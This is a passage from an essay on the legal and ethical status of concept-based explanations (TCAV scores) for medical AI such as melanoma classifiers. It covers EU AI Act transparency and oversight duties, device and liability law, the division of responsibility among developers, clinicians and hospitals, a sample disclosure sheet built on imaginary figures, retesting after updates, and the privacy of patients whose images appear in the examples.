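- the measures for human oversight, including any technical help with interpreting the output

The words "where applicable" suggest that the developer of a system with no explanation feature has nothing to report under that item. On a stricter reading, the general duty of transparency could require an explanation if a hospital could not use an output appropriately without one. Even then, the developer could choose a method other than TCAV.

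*Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as a way to help meet several parts of Article 13. This is the guide's interpretation, not part of the law, and it fits class-wide TCAV scores less well than methods that explain single predictions. A TCAV score could appear in the instructions as background about the system, but it couldn't replace the required information about accuracy.

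If a developer includes the score, it must be correct, like the rest of the instructions. The statement "the network relies on irregular streaks" is wrong if the network relies on ink. But the sentence "the TCAV score for irregular streaks is 0.9" could accurately report the calculation and still give doctors the same false impression. Article 13 also requires the information to be clear and comprehensible, which is a reason to object to such a sentence. The article doesn't specify what evidence a developer needs to show that an explanation is correct.

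Technical standards could fill this gap. A system that follows the official standards for the Act will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. If a standard required developers to test explanations on networks known to use particular signs, a notified body would have something definite to check.

The duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy may be more useful to patients than any explanation. The developer of a melanoma network who knows that surgical ink causes false alarms would have to say so in the instructions. The hospital would not need to know the TCAV score, even if TCAV had helped the developer find the problem.

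### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
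- decide not to use the system, or reject its output
- interrupt the system safely

The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output correctly. TCAV could be one of these tools, but the article doesn't require developers to provide it. Providing it wouldn't be enough either, because the requirement is that people can interpret the output correctly. A tool that led doctors to misinterpret the output would count against the developer.

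Adding an explanation could make Article 14 harder to satisfy, because explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice. A developer who shows a concept score beside each diagnosis therefore has good reason to test whether doctors still reject the network's mistakes, though the article doesn't expressly require that test.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that Article 14 requires developers to enable users to be aware of automation bias, and question whether the Act should instead regulate the bias itself. A prominent warning and some training material might satisfy a literal reading of the requirement, even if doctors still accepted wrong diagnoses as often as before.

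Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty falls only on the developer. The developer must enable people to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the hospital and can depend on things the developer doesn't control, such as how work is organised. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but it doesn't give hospitals the specific duty about automation bias.

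Their other main objection is that the duty is hard to enforce, because proving automation bias often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This is less of a problem in some areas of medicine. A biopsy can usually show whether a mole was a melanoma, so researchers can count how often doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI. But a doctor might have made the same mistake without the AI, so a regulator would need to compare doctors who saw the advice with doctors who didn't. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards would also be a good place to require such comparisons.

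The EU may limit Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited because device law already protects people at least as well. The Omnibus allows this for both articles if this doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. Developers therefore don't yet know exactly what they will have to do in 2028.

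### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

However, the Article 86 right covers only systems listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists the annex's eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, but not medical diagnosis. Article 86 therefore does not cover a network that diagnoses melanoma if it is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Systems that triage emergency patients can also be medical devices, but Article 86 covers them because Annex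 III lists them under essential services.

Where the right applies, the deployer must give the explanation, so a patient would ask the hospital and not the developer. The article requires the hospital to give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A class-wide TCAV score wouldn't satisfy this requirement. A hospital could satisfy it without one, for example by saying that the software rated the patient as low priority and a nurse confirmed the rating after measuring their blood pressure. The article sets no procedure for checking that the explanation is correct.

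The Omnibus doesn't make clear whether anyone can use this right yet. It didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. A hospital could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover, while a patient could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to delay the right.

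### Claims about devices and liability for defects

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021. Article 7 bans labels, instructions and advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance, for example by attributing to the device a property it doesn't have. The regulation doesn't require concept scores. But a company that advertises a network as looking for "the same signs as a dermatologist" is attributing a property to it, and the melanoma audit by Nicolson and colleagues suggests that a high TCAV score is weak support for that claim.

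The regulation also requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended. For a network that is only meant to detect melanoma, this evidence mainly concerns its diagnoses. If the manufacturer says that the device also shows doctors the reasons for each diagnosis, the evidence should arguably cover those reasons too, although the regulation has no specific test for explanations.

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and it counts software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

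Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A TCAV score wouldn't satisfy any requirement of the directive or protect a manufacturer from a claim. But internal scores that pointed to a shortcut could become evidence in court, especially if the manufacturer never followed them up. Courts also consider how a manufacturer presents a product when they decide whether it is defective, so a misleading on-screen explanation could support a claim.

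### The United States

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It isn't intended to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from devices such as ECG machines.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
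- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyses images fails the first condition, however good its explanations are. The retinal, skin and tissue networks discussed earlier would therefore not qualify, and neither would AiTiALVSD, which analyses ECGs.

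Explanations can affect whether software that works from health records is exempt from needing the Food and Drug Administration's permission to go on sale. If the software recommends a lower drug dose and shows the kidney test and the guideline behind the recommendation, a doctor can check both. A TCAV score wouldn't be enough for the exemption, because it doesn't give the basis for a recommendation about one patient. An incorrect explanation wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't show the real basis. But since exempt software doesn't need permission, a company may not have to prove to the agency beforehand that its explanations are correct.

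In 2024, the agency and the Canadian and British regulators published principles on transparency for software that does count as a device. The principles recommend giving users clear information about a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025 also covers transparency. A correct concept score could be part of the information about a device's logic, but neither document requires one, because neither is binding. US law does prohibit false or misleading labelling of medical devices, and this applies to any concept scores a company includes in its labelling.

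## Who answers for a misleading explanation and what developers should disclose

Imagine that a dermatologist photographs a mole and the hospital's software classifies it as harmless. The sentence "Regular pigmentation is important to this model" appears beside the result. The pigmentation does look regular, so the dermatologist decides against a biopsy. The mole is an early melanoma, and the network was responding to the lighting in the photograph. A court can decide who pays compensation, but that doesn't settle who is morally responsible. It could be the developer who displayed the sentence, the dermatologist who believed it or the hospital that bought the software.

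Medical ethicists have not agreed on who is responsible for a misleading explanation. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician and two that point out that vendors and developers increasingly influence the decisions. Several writers propose sharing responsibility, but according to *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, few explain how clinicians and developers should divide it.

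### The developer's share

Many philosophers hold people responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood its likely consequences. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) traces these two conditions to Aristotle. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) applies similar conditions to software companies. Companies choose to sell medical AI and can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong and that doctors will sometimes accept its mistakes. The paper concludes that companies and clinicians share responsibility, in proportions that depend on the case.

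For concept scores, there is an argument that the developer carries most of it:

1. The developer decides whether to calculate the scores and whether to display them.
2. The developer chooses the concepts, the examples and the layer, and each choice can change the score.
3. Usually only the developer can test the result, because this takes access to the network's activations and gradients.
4. Published studies have shown that scores can be wrong and that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice, so the harm is foreseeable.

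One objection, which Giubilini (2025) attributes to the philosopher Andreas Matthias in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, is that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. This may partly excuse a wrong diagnosis, but it is a poor excuse for a misleading explanation, because the developer could have tested the score or left it off the screen.

A developer might instead print a warning that concept scores can be inaccurate. Smith and colleagues think these "user beware" warnings remove only some of a company's responsibility, because the company knows that clinicians will miss some errors. A general warning is little help to the dermatologist, who can't tell which scores are wrong. A specific warning, such as "our tests could not separate regular from irregular pigmentation", would be more useful, but a developer with that test result would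 have a good reason not to display the score.

The third premise is the most likely to fail. If a developer gave a hospital with the right staff the concept examples and access to the network's activations and gradients, the hospital could repeat much of the analysis. It would then share responsibility for an error it could have found.

### The clinician's share

Clinicians often accept full responsibility. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study about cancer care, one participant said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI".

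Giubilini's distinction between being answerable and being blameworthy helps explain what is right about this. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own doesn't deserve blame. But he caused a harm he had a duty to guard against, so he owes the family an explanation and an apology. A doctor who misses a skin cancer after relying on AI is answerable in the same way.

Whether the dermatologist is also to blame depends on what she could have known. If the mole had obvious signs of melanoma, or her training had covered the limits of class-wide scores, she deserves some blame. If the mole looked ordinary and nobody had told her what the sentence meant, the developer deserves much more.

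*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) argues that doctors can use unexplained AI responsibly, as they use clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. The comparison works for an unexplained diagnosis but less well for a false explanation, which looks like additional evidence.

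Experience with the software also does little to help clinicians judge its explanations. *Diffused responsibility* describes a clinician who disagrees with the software but follows it because it has always been right before. A dermatologist can check the software's past diagnoses against biopsies, but biopsies don't show whether its explanations were correct.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb the blame for systems they can't control, much as a heat sink absorbs heat. They add that doctors normally learn from their mistakes, which is hard if nobody knows why the software went wrong.

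Full responsibility might at least make doctors more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

| Responsibility arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
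|---|---|---|
| None stated | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, but the study was too small, at 24 physicians per group, to rule out a change of about nine percentage points in either direction. Equal responsibility clearly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy, and may have reduced accuracy too (p = 0.07). The reminders helped, but the main results don't separate good advice from bad. Physicians who got reminders changed their answers more often than the control group, so they may simply have switched to the AI's answers, which were usually right.

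The evidence is limited because the cases were simulated and no patients were at risk, but it suggests that blame alone won't make doctors vigilant, and that telling them they share responsibility equally could make things worse. Giving the developer, the hospital and the doctor specific tasks seems safer than giving each a percentage of the blame.

### The hospital's share

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* holds institutions, as well as clinicians, responsible for the systems they select, configure and approve. The hospital in the example could have asked for evidence behind the sentence about pigmentation, had it removed from the screen, or taught staff what it meant. Smith and colleagues add that doctors are less free to refuse a tool that their hospital has bought and expects them to use. A hospital that applies this pressure takes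 on some of the responsibility.

Hospitals can also test predictions on their own patients. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Ben, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83, but researchers at one medical centre measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could have discovered this from its own alerts and patient records, without seeing inside the model, but it can't check a concept score that way.

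Many hospitals don't carry out checks that they could do. Among US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 70.7% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models and 56.9% checked for bias, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas evaluate their models less often. A small hospital without data specialists can't reasonably take on the same share of the responsibility as a large university hospital, but it can still refuse to display an explanation for which the developer has no evidence.

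### Evidence for an audit and for a clinician's screen

In an internal audit, a falsely high score only wastes some time. The most dangerous mistake is a low score for a shortcut that the network uses, because it can let a faulty product reach patients.

Suppose that 10 of 100 melanoma networks rely on rulers in the photographs. An audit misses three of them and wrongly flags nine of the other 90. It clears 84 networks, of which three, or 3.6%, rely on rulers. That is lower than the original 10%, so the audit is useful, but it is not enough to declare a network free of the shortcut. Developers therefore need to know how often their method misses shortcuts in networks deliberately trained to use them. They should also test for important suspected shortcuts directly, for instance by adding rulers to photographs, even when the concept score is low.

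When clinicians see an explanation, the main danger is that a wrong one leads them to trust a wrong diagnosis. The developer needs evidence that the explanation is usually correct for individual patients, and a trial with clinicians that includes wrong diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers would also record how often clinicians override the AI.

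Developers can reasonably run an audit themselves, since they are the ones who will act on it. But they have a commercial interest in a good result when explanations are shown to doctors, so clinicians from outside the company should examine the system. Smith and colleagues recommend outside reviews and trials before clinical use, with the results published.

### Whether to show explanations at all

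Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues for showing explanations even though they only approximate what a model does. It cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. With the maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

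They also point out that human experts often can't report how they really reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on their explanations. However, a dermatologist can question a colleague about an odd explanation, which isn't possible with a concept score. Hatherley and colleagues discuss a manager who rejects a proposal by citing a lack of money when the true reason is self-interest. The lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, a doctor who reads "irregular streaks" and sees none may conclude that the melanoma diagnosis is wrong. If the network never used streaks, their absence isn't evidence against its diagnosis.

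Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing over-reliance on AI by making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, or wait 30 seconds for it. These precautions are sensible for any AI advice, but they don't make an incorrect explanation more accurate.

The best argument against withholding explanations is that patients and doctors may need them to contest a result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines how much explanations help with this, using decisions such as loan refusals. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances, it proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant's case, and the decision about the applicant could still be right.

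They identify three stronger grounds for overturning a decision, which also make sense for a melanoma diagnosis:

- Equally well-supported models disagree about the case.
- The model received incorrect information, such as another patient's photograph.
- The model ignored decisive evidence, such as a biopsy result.

A class-wide concept score is weaker than the local explanations that critics object to, because it doesn't describe how the network treats cases similar to a particular patient's. It may still prompt a useful check. For example, a patient who learns that the network responds to lighting could ask for a new photograph.

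Other information can help patients more than an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that a model's uncertainty about a decision can support a challenge, though it isn't really an explanation. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* lists four things that the ethicists Ploug and Holm think patients should be able to ask about: the use of their data, possible bias, the AI's performance and its role in the decision. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients need a human review and a reasonable alternative as well as information.

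Developers should therefore keep class-wide scores off the diagnostic screen until a trial shows that the scores help. Patients lose little from this if they can get the other information and a second opinion. Developers should still make the scores, and the results of tests on them, available to hospitals, regulators and patients who want to challenge a diagnosis.

### A one-page disclosure for a melanoma classifier

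Safety engineers already use a document called a safety case, in which developers argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Habli and colleagues consider it essential for medical AI, partly because writing one exposes hidden assumptions. A disclosure for concept scores could be a much shorter version. The classifier below is imaginary, and so are all the figures:

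| Item | What the developer discloses | Why it is there | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We use the scores to look for shortcuts. Doctors don't see them during diagnosis. | The evidence needed depends on the use. | The hospital, by looking at the software |
| Who chose the examples | Three dermatologists labelled pictures without seeing the scores. We kept 90 pictures of irregular streaks on which all three agreed. | The pictures define the concept, and doctors may disagree about a sign. | Other dermatologists, by relabelling a sample |
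| Which patients | The pictures come from two German clinics, and 94% of the patients had light skin. Comparison pictures came from the same clinics. | A vector can pick up skin colour or the type of camera. | The clinics, or an auditor with access to their records |
| Layers | We chose four layers in advance. Streaks scored 0.81, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.44. Rulers scored 0.52, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.50. | A developer could otherwise report only the most convenient layer. | An auditor with access to the network |
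| Known-answer models | The correct concept scored highest in 14 of 20 networks, each trained to use one known concept. | This shows how often the method finds the right concept. | An independent laboratory, by training similar networks |
| Shuffled-label models | Streaks scored above 0.7 in 3 of 10 networks trained on shuffled labels. | A high score is less convincing if networks that learned nothing useful also get one. | An independent laboratory |
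| Retraining | In five retrained networks, streaks raised the melanoma logit in three and lowered it in two. Rulers had no significant effect in any. | The result may apply to only one version. | An auditor with the training data |
| Direct test | Placing a ruler beside 200 harmless moles changed one diagnosis. | This tests the network itself, without relying on a concept vector. | The hospital, using its own photographs |
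| Limits | The scores can't show why one patient received a diagnosis, or whether it is correct. | Readers may mistake a class-wide score for a reason. | The hospital, by asking staff what they think the scores mean |
| Version and contact | This applies to version 3.2 only. Our safety officer answers questions within ten working days. | Retraining can change the scores, and someone must answer for them. | Anyone who uses the software |

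A hospital that read this sheet should ignore the score for streaks. It differs between layers, changes direction after retraining, and isn't much higher than the scores of some networks that learned nothing about melanoma. The result for rulers is more reassuring, mainly because of the direct test. Without that test, the low scores would be weak evidence, because the method failed to find the right concept in six of the 20 known-answer networks.

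If the developer wanted to show explanations to doctors, the sheet would also need an error rate for individual patients and the results of a trial with clinicians. If the score for streaks did poorly in tests, reporting those results wouldn't excuse displaying it.

The hospital can check only a few of these items on its own. Most of the rest would require the developer to give an independent auditor access to the network and its data. Hatherley and colleagues favour combining explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations", which cover how a company designed its system, what it did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust it. The sheet supplies some of this information, but the hospital has to rely on the company's figures until someone outside the company has checked them.

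### Retesting after an update

After retraining a network, the developer has to recompute the scores and repeat the direct tests. Until then, the old scores should not appear on any screen or document for the new version. The known-answer tests probably don't need to be repeated if the network's design and the TCAV procedure stay the same, because those tests measure how well the method works on networks of that kind.

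Some updates don't affect the TCAV scores. If the developer only lowers the cut-off for calling a mole a melanoma, the logits stay the same, so the scores do too. But the hospital needs to know that the number of false alarms will change.

Ben argues that an update should trigger a review, without anyone having to complain first, if it might change a device's performance or how clinicians interpret it. After the maker of the Epic Sepsis Model replaced it, a study of the new version found that its performance varied considerably between institutions and recommended local testing. Hospitals should therefore test updates themselves and record which version produced each diagnosis, so that reviewers can later find the disclosure for that version.

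Problems can also arise without an update. A clinic may buy a new camera or start treating different patients, and the old concept examples may no longer resemble its photographs. Habli and colleagues therefore want safety checks to continue throughout a system's use. Ben suggests setting limits in advance, for example on how often doctors override the software, and naming the person who must respond when the numbers cross them.

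### Privacy of the patients in the examples

Explanations can reveal information about the patients whose pictures trained a network. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data. In *Translating theory into practice*, Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023) tested such attacks on networks trained on skin pictures, retinal photographs and artificial images. In theory, concept explanations could make a network up to 16% more vulnerable than explanations that mark important pixels. In more realistic attacks, the additional risk from explanations was negligible.

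Lucieri and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much one person's data can affect the network. It made concept vectors harder to compute, and in some settings it failed to stop the attacks or made them easier. Developers can't assume differential privacy will protect patients' privacy without affecting the explanations.

These experiments concerned the pictures used to train the networks. Concept examples from a clinic pose a more ordinary privacy risk, because the developer has to store them and auditors may need to see them. A skin photograph can include a tattoo or part of a face, and a rare condition may identify someone even without a name. Developers can remove names and crop pictures, and auditors can examine the pictures at the clinic instead of taking copies. The public disclosure should describe patients only in groups large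 enough that nobody can identify an individual.

Scores can also be manipulated through the examples, so developers need to protect these files from tampering as well as from leaks.
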